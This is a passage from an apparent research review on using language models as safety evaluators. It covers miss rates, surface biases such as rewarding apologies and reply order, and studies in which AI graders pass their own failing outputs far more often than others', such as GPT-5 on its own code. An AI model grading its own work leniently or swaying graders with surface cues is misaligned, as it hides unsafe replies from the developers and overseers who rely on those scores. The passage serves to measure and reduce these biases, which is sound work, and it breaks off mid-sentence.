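DeepSeek-Chat missed 20 of the 102 pairs in which people saw increased harm (a 20% miss rate) and flagged 15 of the other 98 (a 15% false alarm rate). But Pan and colleagues drew half of the sample from pairs that at least one evaluator had flagged. Such pairs were much less common in the full test set, where the audit flagged 435 of 1,624 cases.

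The weighting that corrects a miss rate in production traffic can also correct the one in this sample. People confirmed 82 of the 97 pairs that DeepSeek-Chat flagged in the sample, and found harm in 20 of the 103 it passed. If these proportions hold across the full test set, DeepSeek-Chat caught about 368 harmful cases and missed about 231. The miss rate is then 39%, almost twice the sample's, while overall agreement stays at 82%. This estimate is rough because the audit also used the toxicity classifier to choose candidates for DeepSeek-Chat to confirm, but it shows that overall agreement depends little on the misses.

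Harm is rarer still in ordinary use, which lowers kappa. If 1% of a chatbot's replies were harmful and the evaluator's error rates stayed the same as in the sample, it would still agree with people on 85% of replies, but its kappa would be about 0.08 and only one in twenty of its flags would be correct.

The figures in *Chain of Risk* have a different weakness, which is that they include many easy agreements. Each rater scored the 80 texts on 20 principles, giving 1,600 scores per rater, but most principles are irrelevant to a given text. For example, a reply about poisoning food raises no copyright question, so every rater gives it a 1 for intellectual property.

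Kappa only partly corrects for such easy matches. Suppose each of 80 texts touches on exactly one principle, and people call 60 texts unsafe under that principle and 20 safe. An evaluator that simply recognises the topic and always flags it matches people on 1,580 of 1,600 scores and has a kappa of 0.85. Its kappa for whether each text is unsafe at all is zero. The evaluators that Li and colleagues used surely did better than this, but a kappa pooled over all principles can't show how much better. Li and colleagues don't report a miss rate for whole texts, which would have been more informative.

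### When people and evaluators disagree about safety by a factor of five

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three human annotators on 242 conversations between customers and voice agents, which are automated systems that handle a company's calls. Half the conversations were about retail orders and half about telephone service. Two of the metrics measured safety. "Irreversible action safety" is the share of risky actions, such as cancellations and charges, that the agent took only after the customer explicitly confirmed them. "Safety recall" is the number of confirmations the agent requested divided by the number it should have requested.

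In the telephone-service conversations, the main annotator's average score for irreversible action safety was 0.99, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.20 and GPT-5 averaged 0.19. For safety recall, the annotator averaged 0.86, GPT-4.1 0.19 and GPT-5 0.20. These were the largest gaps among the metrics scored from 0 to 1. All three annotators gave high safety scores in these conversations, so the gaps don't depend on one lenient person. The gaps were smaller in retail, where the human averages for the two metrics were 0.69 and 0.59 and the evaluators' averages ranged from 0.40 to 0.51.

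By Singh and colleagues' own definitions, the evaluators were much harsher than the people, because they gave lower scores and a higher score means that the agent asked for confirmation more reliably. Singh and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people were stricter about safety and the evaluators overlooked safety events. A developer who accepted this conclusion and made the evaluator stricter would widen the gap between its scores and people's.

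They suggest correcting each metric with a linear formula,

ĥ = αa + β,

where a is the evaluator's score, ĥ is the predicted human score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each metric. They did not fit the formula or test it, so no metric has yet been repaired this way. Their figures do allow a crude test of a simpler correction that only multiplies the score. The conversations covered three versions of the agent, which received no information about the user, a fixed description of the user, or information inferred during the conversation. The table takes the ratio of human to GPT-5 scores for the agent without user information and applies it to GPT-5's scores for the agent with inferred information.

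| Metric (telephone service) | Human score | GPT-5 score | GPT-5 score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on key details, such as phone numbers | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| User effort, such as repeating or correcting something | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Turn efficiency | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Irreversible action safety | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.42 |
| Safety recall | 0.82 | 0.27 | 1.42 |

The multiplier would nearly correct the scores for key details and user effort, but it would push both safety scores far above 1. It works better for the agent with a fixed description of the user, where the corrected safety scores are 1.00 and 0.91, compared with human scores of 1.00 and 0.83. A developer can't know in advance which result to expect for a new version of the agent.

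Even a correction that matched the evaluator's average scores to the human averages would not be enough, because it couldn't separate careful agents from reckless ones if the evaluator gave both the same score. Ruling this out requires comparing verdicts on individual conversations, but Singh and colleagues compared averages. Their high correlations between human and evaluator scores in retail, 0.91 and 0.94, are therefore weak support for a correction. They show that metrics with high human scores also tended to get high evaluator scores, but not that the evaluators could tell a safe conversation from an unsafe one.

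### Unclear rules and missing context

Part of the gap in the telephone-service scores probably comes from an unclear rule. When a customer's SIM card is locked, the safe course is to transfer the call to a human employee. Singh and colleagues struggled to state this clearly in the rubric. The evaluators sometimes credited the agent for handing over a risky action and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the job, whereas human raters could use their judgement. A worked example of a correct transfer might fix this more reliably than a multiplier.

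Human raters may also know more about the policy than the evaluator does. The annotators in *Safer or Luckier?* had special training, with a detailed rubric and many examples, while the models received much less guidance, so some of the disagreement in that study may reflect different instructions. A developer can easily remove this difference by giving the evaluator the annotators' full guidance.

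Pan and colleagues measured how missing context affects their evaluator's accuracy. The evaluator normally received the correct answer to the question along with the two explanations. When they replaced the correct answer with one predicted by a model, the audit's miss rate rose from 19% to 31%, and the share of its flags that were correct fell from 72% to 58%. Without the correct answer, the evaluator often mistook a justified mention of a group difference for harm.

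In a medical conversation, the missing context may be something the user said earlier. If the user mentioned arm pain three messages ago and the evaluator is given only the last question, an antacid looks like reasonable advice, but a physician who has read the whole conversation will call the same reply dangerous. Rewording the rubric won't help until the evaluator is given the earlier messages.

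### Long conversations and other countries

Showing the evaluator the whole conversation creates a different difficulty, because it has to connect facts that are far apart. In the voice-agent study, one metric was the number of turns the agent needed to recover from an error, such as a misheard name. The evaluator has to find the error, find where the agent fixes it, and count the turns in between. Every recovery takes at least one turn by definition. In the telephone-service conversations, the annotators' averages were all above 1, but the evaluators' averages ranged from about 0.2 to 1.2.

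This metric was hard for people too. For one version of the agent, the three annotators' averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns, even though people spent roughly half an hour on each conversation. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern, in which people agreed less with each other and with evaluators on reasoning traces than on final answers, and attributed it to the traces being longer and noisier. An evaluator tested only on single replies is therefore poorly suited to judging harm that builds up over many messages.

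Language matters partly because safety advice depends on the country. Hisada and colleagues graded the same replies with a machine-translated HealthBench rubric and with one that physicians had adapted to Japan. The physicians replaced foreign emergency numbers with 119, for example, and blood-pressure guidelines and medicines with those used in Japan. Among the criteria whose wording differed, 17.7% of verdicts changed. When the evaluator graded the same items again without changing the rubric, 7.3% changed, so the rubric accounts for much of the difference.

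The ranking of the 18 chatbots stayed similar (Kendall's tau was 0.82, where 1 means an identical order), so a developer who looked only at the ranking could miss the problem. The translated rubric can penalise a correct statement about a Japanese cough syrup because the criterion describes a foreign product with different ingredients. An evaluator that understands Japanese perfectly may still return the wrong verdict, and so might an English-speaking physician using the same rubric.

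### Apologies, sources and word order

An evaluator can agree with people for the wrong reason. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request. If 80% of the safe replies in a labelled set contain an apology, an evaluator can match many of the labels by looking for apologies.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by pairing each reply with an otherwise identical copy that began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. For example, one request was for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the altered reply contained the apology followed by all the tweets. Both versions were equally safe, so an evaluator should have judged them a tie.

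In a more realistic test, they compared replies from two chatbots, added the apology to all the replies from one of them, and measured how much that chatbot's win rate changed. They also swapped the order in which the evaluator read the replies. The table shows the results for six of the eleven evaluators. In the first column, 100 would mean the evaluator always preferred the copy with the apology. In the last column, a positive number means a preference for whichever reply came first.

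| Evaluator | Net preference for the copy with an apology | Change in win rate from an apology (points) | Change in win rate from order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 4 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |

Most of the evaluators chose the reply with the apology more often, though Command R chose it less often. The effect was smaller when the two replies differed in substance, but a shift of 10 to 15 points could still reverse the ranking of two similar chatbots. Adding a fake reference to Wikipedia and academic research lowered a reply's win rate by up to 8 points. Making a reply longer without changing its meaning, or ending it with a friendly offer of further help, had little effect in this test.

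Larger models matched people's verdicts more often than smaller models from the same family, but they were not consistently harder to mislead. All eleven models are old, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current evaluators. The objection to relying on agreement alone still applies, because an evaluator that has learned to reward apologies can agree with human labels on a set full of apologetic refusals.

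Combining several evaluators helped only partly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority vote of a jury made up of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Claude tended to prefer the second reply and Llama the first, so their preferences partly cancelled out. The jury was less sensitive than most single evaluators to apologies and the order of the replies, but both still influenced it. The researchers also chose its members using results from the same test, so it might do worse on new replies.

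A developer can test a medical evaluator the same way, by adding "I'm so sorry you're going through this" to replies that physicians have labelled unsafe and counting how many of the evaluator's verdicts change to "safe". The added sentence doesn't make the replies any less dangerous, so the verdicts shouldn't change. The test needs no new labels, and it matters most when the verdicts serve as a training reward.

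Surface features also cause false alarms. Pan and colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier on replies to hateful prompts and asked people to review the small set of replies whose hate scores rose most after training. People judged 61% of these replies to be rebuttals of hate, 22% to be neutral mentions and only 8% to be truly hateful. A reply has to name the group under attack to defend it, and the classifier apparently reacted to the name. An evaluator based on a large language model may handle such cases better, but DeepSeek-Chat's false alarms in the same study also often involved harmless explanations that mentioned demographic groups.

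### Can an evaluator that matches human agreement replace people?

Li and colleagues treat their evaluators as a reliable proxy for human safety judgements because the evaluators agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. An evaluator can't be expected to match raters who don't match one another, but it may make the same mistake every time, whereas people's disagreements are often random slips that a second opinion corrects.

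Suppose a balanced sample has 1,000 replies, 500 of them unsafe, and each physician independently misjudges a random 15% of replies. Two physicians then agree on 74.5% of replies, with a kappa of 0.49, which is close to the figures for the Japanese physicians. Suppose also that an evaluator passes 100 unsafe replies that recommend a doctor too late, like the chest-pain reply, but judges the other 900 correctly. It agrees with each physician on 78% of replies, with a kappa of 0.56.

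The evaluator does better than the physicians by this comparison, but it misses 20% of unsafe replies, compared with 15% for a single physician and about 6% for a majority vote of three physicians. It also misses every late referral, so running it again or grading more replies won't reveal this error. It would therefore rate a chatbot that often gives late referrals as much safer than it is.

The way researchers settle disagreements can also make an evaluator look closer to human performance than it is. In *JHealthBench-L*, the evaluators' F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85 measure agreement with final labels, which a review group settled after the physicians had disagreed, while the physicians' lower score of 0.76 measures agreement between two individual physicians. Each verdict is a yes or a no, so whenever two physicians disagree, the final label matches one of them. They disagreed on 24.4% of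 the items, so if the review group left the other verdicts alone, the average physician matched the final labels on about 88%. F1 and raw agreement are different measures, but the evaluators' apparent lead probably disappears when physicians are also compared with the final labels.

The same adjustment widens the gap in DART. The two annotators' kappa of 0.72 implies that they agreed on roughly 86% of the pairs, because about half of the labels were positive. They settled their disagreements by discussion, so each annotator's original labels matched the final ones on about 93% of the pairs, a kappa near 0.86. DeepSeek-Chat's kappa of 0.66 is about 0.20 below that, but only 0.06 below the annotators' agreement with each other. The adjustment favours the annotators, though, because they helped set the final labels.

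A fairer test needs at least four people to label the same replies. The researcher leaves out one person, takes the majority vote of three others, and compares both the left-out person and the evaluator with that vote. Repeating this for each person shows how the evaluator's miss rate compares with a typical individual's for each type of harm. If the evaluator does as well in every category, the researcher has a good case for letting it replace one rater. To replace the whole panel, it would have to match the panel's majority vote, which is a much higher standard.

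Even this test can't reveal mistakes that the people and the evaluator share. Raters without medical training might also think a referral in a few days is sensible, and the evaluator would then agree with them perfectly. A specialist or a record of what happened to the patient might reveal the mistake, but more raters with the same background won't.

The rubric may also be too narrow. Li and colleagues tried to make models safer by altering their internal activations, and one setting appeared to cut the unsafe rate by 65 percentage points on 20 prompts. When they read the outputs, they found repetitive or off-topic text, which an evaluator may rate as safe because it contains no usable harmful instructions. A person following the same rubric could give the same verdict. A meaningless reply is still dangerous for someone with chest pain, so the rubric also has to cover whether the reply tells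 them to get help.

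## When the evaluator grades its own outputs

A developer may use the same model to write a chatbot's replies and to grade them, as Reani and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3. If the model grades its own replies higher than another model's, the grades may be correct, because its medical advice may be better. The preference is unjustified when the model grades its own reply above a better one, or passes its own reply even though it is unsafe.

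Average grades can't show whether an evaluator's preference for its own replies is deserved, so researchers need an outside measure of which reply is better. They also have to rule out ignorance as the cause of a mistaken grade. An evaluator that would itself recommend an antacid for chest pain may pass a reply that does the same because it doesn't recognise the emergency. It would then pass that advice from any model.

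### Self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own texts because they recognise them. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then read pairs of summaries without author names, one its own and the other by another model or a person. In one test it was asked to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

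The researchers had no independent ratings of the summaries' quality, so they showed self-preference indirectly. If one model is 60% confident that its own summary beats a rival's, the rival should be only 40% confident in its own. For every pair of models, the two confidence levels added up to more than 100%, so at least one model was overrating its own summaries.

To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate after training on 500 articles. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. This also held when they trained a model on one news collection and tested it on the other. As a check, they fine-tuned other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, and these followed the same trend.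 Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which might raise both the recognition and preference scores. The researchers call the evidence for a causal link initial.

They also labeled the summaries with author names, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the other model had written it. Swapping the names had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail, or on Llama 2 with either dataset.

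### Twelve evaluators on three benchmarks

Pombal and colleagues made up for the missing quality measure by choosing criteria that a program can check. They used IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. For the programming problems, the evaluator had to judge whether a piece of code would pass each test. No program can check HealthBench's medical criteria, so they treated the majority vote of five large models as correct.

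Twelve models wrote outputs and then graded everyone's. The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed and counted how often the evaluator wrongly marked them as met, which corresponds to the miss rate of a safety evaluator. Their measure is

self-preference ratio = miss rate on own outputs / average miss rate on unrelated models' outputs.

An evaluator that passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 6 / 4 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Dividing by the rate for unrelated models keeps an evaluator from looking biased just because it is lenient with every model. The denominator leaves out other models from the evaluator's own family, which many evaluators also favoured.

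| Evaluator | IFEval ratio | LiveCodeBench ratio | LiveCodeBench accuracy | HealthBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 46% | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 74% | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 77% | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 77% | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 79% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 67% | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 79% | 1.06 |
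| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 65% | 1.12 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 91% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 97% | 1.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 92% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 95% | 0.93 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate evaluator on LiveCodeBench but had by far the highest ratio. Its own code failed 337 tests, and it marked 128 of those failures (38%) as passes, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. These errors barely lowered its accuracy because they made up only about 0.2% of its roughly 70,000 verdicts on all twelve models.

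The same error rates would badly distort a safety score. Suppose 5.8% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, the same as the share of tests that GPT-5's code failed. An evaluator that misses 38% of its own chatbot's unsafe replies would catch only 3.6 per 100 replies. It would catch 5.7 per 100 from an equally unsafe but unrelated chatbot. Ignoring false alarms, the evaluator's own chatbot would look more than a third safer.

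An evaluator can have a low ratio and still be bad at catching failures. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B has a ratio of 1.03 because it passed nearly every failure, 99% of its own and 96% of those by unrelated models. GPT-5 has a higher ratio, even though it passed only 22% of its own failures and 15% of those by unrelated models. GPT-5's ratio is also very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 2.53), because it failed only 32 instructions and passed 7 of those failures. Only two evaluators showed a statistically significant self-preference on this benchmark.

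On HealthBench, GPT-5 passed 8.3% of its own failing replies and 5.4% of those by unrelated models. In five of the twelve comparisons, the evaluator passed a smaller share of its own failing replies than of others'. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, passed 17% of its own and 24% of the others'.

These medical ratios depend on what the panel of five counted as a failure. One of the five was GPT-oss-120B, a relative of GPT-5, and when Pombal and colleagues removed it, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. But no physician judged the cases where GPT-5 credited its own reply and the panel didn't. GPT-5 may have been right in some of these cases, since the panel scored its medical replies highest.

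### What the bias does to scores and medical criteria

Pombal and colleagues measured the effect on HealthBench scores by comparing each evaluator's scores with the panel's and subtracting the evaluator's average leniency. By this measure, GPT-5 overscored its own outputs by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B overscored its own by 10.9.

Adding these bonuses to the panel's scores shows how each evaluator would change a ranking. The panel put GPT-5 about 8 points ahead of GPT-oss-120B, its closest competitor, and GPT-5's own grading would widen that lead to about 14. The panel also put GPT-5 23.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's grading would erase almost all of that lead, because Gemma overrated itself and also underrated GPT-5 by 12.5 points. Self-preference accounts for less than half of this distortion, so using another evaluator's grades for Gemma's outputs wouldn't fix the ranking.

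The bias varied by medical topic. Pombal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 212,000 verdicts to see which kinds of criteria increase self-preference. For criteria about emergency referrals, an evaluator's odds of wrongly crediting its own reply, compared with another model's, were about twice as high as for criteria without a topic label (95% interval 1.2 to 3.9). The estimate for communication criteria was higher, at 6.5 times, but its interval runs from about 1 to 38. Criteria that describe a fault, such as offering a diagnosis too early, raised these odds by only about 8%.

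The grade for the chest-pain reply depends on an emergency referral, so a model that wrote the reply would be an especially doubtful judge of it. However, the estimate comes from a sample of 400 conversations and averages across evaluators, some of which favoured their own outputs and some of which didn't.

### Another model's equally wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier researchers mistook an evaluator's ignorance for self-preference. Researchers typically took questions the evaluator had answered wrongly, had it choose between its own answer and a correct one, and counted votes for its own as bias. But these questions are hard for the evaluator, so it may be guessing, or it might choose the same wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

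Their control works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the evaluator's answer is worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Show the evaluator both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace its own answer with another model's answer to the same question that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability of a vote for that one.
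4. Subtract the probability in step 3 from the one in step 2, and average the difference over all such questions.

A positive result is the extra preference an evaluator shows only when judging its own outputs. Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, with nine datasets and 16 models. The table shows some of the results. MATH-500 has mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions, MBPP-Plus has programming tasks, and AlpacaEval has general requests to a chatbot.

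| Evaluator and task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MBPP-Plus | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
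| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answer a third of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Without that control, the first figure would look like self-preference. For Qwen2.5 72B, a difference of 20 points remains after the control, though it is based on only 20 questions.

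In the full table of 54 results, 28 still show a statistically significant self-preference, and 21 are at or below zero. The paper's best-known figure, 89.6%, is the average relative fall from the first column to the last. The abstract can be read as saying that this share of the self-preference remains after the control, but according to the introduction and conclusion, it disappears. The table supports the second reading, since the falls in its rows average 89.6% if one leaves out the news summaries. Some results fell by more than 100% because they turned negative. Counting each of those falls as exactly 100% still gives an average of about 85%.

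News summarisation is the kind of task on which Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference. With the control, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries much more than its own. This comparison is less convincing than the others because GPT-4's substitutes included the newer models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior to the reference, but a substitute's inferior summary could still have been better than GPT-4's. The same problem can arise in any task without a definite right answer.

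Roytburg and colleagues checked this by limiting substitutes to those with the same wrong final answer as the evaluator, and separately to the two models closest to it in overall accuracy. The broad pattern held, but estimates for individual models changed. Averaged over mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, requiring the same wrong answer lowered Qwen2.5 72B's excess from 12.8 points to 7.9 and raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 4.4 to 13.5. The control is therefore better for showing that much of the earlier evidence was misleading than for ranking individual evaluators.

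### How far the two studies conflict

The two papers conflict much less than they seem to, because they express similar results differently. Suppose an evaluator passes 6% of its own failing outputs and 4% of other models'. Pombal and colleagues would report a ratio of 1.5, meaning a miss rate 50% higher for its own outputs. Roytburg and colleagues would subtract the 4% from the 6%, leaving 2 points, and report that two-thirds of the apparent self-preference had disappeared.

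The same arithmetic gives Pombal and colleagues' twelve evaluators an average fall of 89% on IFEval, 101% on HealthBench and 68% on LiveCodeBench, so on two of the three benchmarks the typical evaluator shows little or no self-preference by either measure. The comparison is loose because one study had evaluators choose between two answers and the other had them check single criteria.

GPT-5's grading of its own code is an exception, since only 5% of its raw miss rate disappears. A strong programmer's remaining bugs tend to be subtle, so GPT-5's failures may simply be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. On HealthBench, the same check gave ratios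 between 1.3 and 1.5.

This check resembles Roytburg and colleagues' control, and GPT-5's bias persists under it. But two programs that fail the same test may not be equally easy to reject, since one may have a single subtle bug while the other is broken throughout.

The studies tested different models, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 or any Claude model as an evaluator, and most of their evaluators were small. Among the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, the excess rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. This fits the high ratios of GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, although GPT-5 is the only model in Pombal and colleagues' study with a high ratio on both code and medicine.

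Even GPT-5's large ratio may come from repeating its own errors rather than recognising its own work. When GPT-5 grades a faulty program it wrote, it may repeat the reasoning that led to the bug and so pass the program. It might pass an identical program by someone else just as readily. A researcher could test this by having another model reproduce the same bug in different code and checking whether GPT-5 passes that too.

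An evaluator may miss unsafe replies in its own outputs because it favours them or because it has the same blind spot when grading as when writing. The cause doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to trust the safety score, since the unsafe replies go unnoticed either way, but the developer needs to know it to choose a remedy. Hiding which model wrote the replies could help against favouritism but not against a shared blind spot, which requires a different evaluator or a human reviewer.

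### Telling the evaluator who wrote the text

The simplest precaution is not to tell the evaluator that it is grading its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such labels affect grading by ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

One experiment was designed to remove the influence of writing style. Each model picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing characters, events, settings and styles. The models then graded one another's selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Because they wrote no stories, they couldn't recognise their own wording. The selections still differed enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made them 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

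Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average grades. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than the others', but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each evaluator, the remaining difference was 0.18 points with all ten models and 0.003 without two that gave almost everything similar grades. Even with all ten, a statistical model that let self-preference vary between evaluators found no significant average effect.

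They next matched selections that an evaluator had graded similarly, and labelled each as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Selections labelled as the evaluator's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's. The true author made no difference. All ten evaluators gave higher grades under the "own" label, but the pattern varied. Compared with its grades without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 points to work labelled as its own and barely changed its grades for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 subtracted 0.34 points from work labelled as another model's.

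These labels didn't name a model, so the effect can't come from a model's reputation. In the 2024 experiment with swapped names, by contrast, GPT-4 might have preferred a summary labelled "GPT-4" because of what it had learned about GPT-4.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models and graded from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall grade by 0.20 points and the grade for novelty by 0.24, but lowered the grade for feasibility by 0.12. A safety evaluator could therefore become stricter or more lenient when an output is labeled as its own. These experiments are not enough to predict which, because neither task involved safety.

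A developer may unintentionally label a reply as the evaluator's own. A prompt such as "review your previous answer" does this, and showing the reply as the evaluator's earlier turn in a conversation might too. The developer can instead present the whole conversation as a quoted document with neutral speaker names. To check whether the label has an effect, they can have the evaluator grade the same replies with neutral names, with an "own" label and with an "other" label, and count the verdicts that change. This check doesn't require people to grade the replies.

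### Hiding or rewriting the style

Even without a label, a model may recognise its own style. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models to guess which outputs were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the average ratio was 1.88 for the evaluator's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and IFEval (1.16 against 1.09). Recognised outputs may also be longer or otherwise harder to grade, so these figures don't prove that hiding the style would lower the ratio.

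Researchers have tried replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing answers so that an evaluator can't recognise its own style. Roytburg and colleagues repeated a reading-comprehension experiment from Mahbub and Feng's 2025 work on this remedy and added their own control, which compared an evaluator's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for other models' wrong answers. The three evaluators had voted for their own wrong answers between 30% and 35% of the time. With the control, Llama 4 Scout showed an excess of 6.5 points, but the other two showed no self-preference, so paraphrasing had no favouritism to remove in those two.

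Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the evaluators, rewrite all the research proposals in a uniform style before grading. The label effect still appeared, so rewriting the text doesn't prevent the effect when the prompt reveals the author.

Rewriting is risky for safety work because small changes in wording can change the right verdict. If the rewriting model turns "see a doctor if it lasts more than a few days" into "seek medical advice", it removes the delay, and the evaluator can't detect that the referral was late. A developer who uses this method should have physicians label a sample of replies before and after rewriting. If the labels change, rewriting has altered the content that the evaluator was meant to grade.

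### Panels, longer reasoning and steering

A panel of different models reduces self-preference but does not remove it. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B. The table compares the ratio for each model's outputs when that model graded them alone and when the panel did.

| Model whose outputs are graded | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, panel | IFEval, alone | IFEval, panel |
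|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The panel cut GPT-5's ratio by about four-fifths, but it still wrongly passed GPT-5's failed tests four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so at least two other models must agree with it before the panel wrongly passes its code. Those models presumably miss some of GPT-5's mistakes too, though models can also make the same errors for other reasons. None of the changes on IFEval was statistically significant.

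Pombal and colleagues also found less self-preference on IFEval when they dropped criteria on which the evaluators often disagreed. For a safety rubric, this could remove the most important criteria. Evaluators might disagree about whether a referral is urgent enough because the question is hard, and dropping that criterion would make the scores more consistent without making the chatbot safer. It is better to use their disagreement to decide which replies a physician should read.

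Changing the question format is an easier way to reduce self-preference. In tests with nine open models on IFEval, self-preference was clearly stronger when the evaluator compared two outputs than when it scored one output or checked single criteria. A developer who has to use a related evaluator would therefore do better not to ask it to choose between its own reply and a competitor's.

Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. On IFEval, high-effort reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to 1.63. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 1.5 and 1.7 at every level of effort. Roytburg and colleagues had five older models reason step by step before choosing between answers. The models' excess preference for their own wrong answers fell in 11 of 15 comparisons, but Qwen2.5 14B's rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points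 on mathematics. The tests with and without reasoning covered different numbers of wrong answers, so the changes may not be due to reasoning alone.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025), by several of the same researchers, tries to suppress self-preference with activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it is grading. A developer who rents an evaluator through a paid interface usually can't use this method, because it needs access to those internals. In the later control, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own worse AlpacaEval replies 39% of the time and for other models' worse replies 32% of the time, so steering against self-preference should aim to lower the first rate to 32%. Any further reduction would have to come from better judgement. An intervention that merely made the model vote against itself would also make it reject its own good replies.

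### Developers who grade their own models

Developers already use language models to grade the safety of their own models. OpenAI describes such graders in an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, and *Who's in Charge?*, discussed earlier, used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify conversations with Claude. Self-preference may be a problem whenever the grader is the same model as the chatbot or a closely related one. The system card or report should therefore name the exact grader, since "an automated evaluation" could mean the model itself, an older version or a competitor's model.

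People can catch the grader's misses only if they grade the same replies, and the clinicians in OpenAI's work on mental distress did not. An outside evaluator can show that a score depends on the choice of grader. In Afrasyab's study, the safety gain measured with Claude Sonnet 5 was about half the gain measured with GPT-5.4-nano. A second evaluator can't show which grader is right, so people still have to label a sample of the replies on which the graders disagree.

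A developer can test for self-preference directly by combining human labels with the control that Roytburg and colleagues use:

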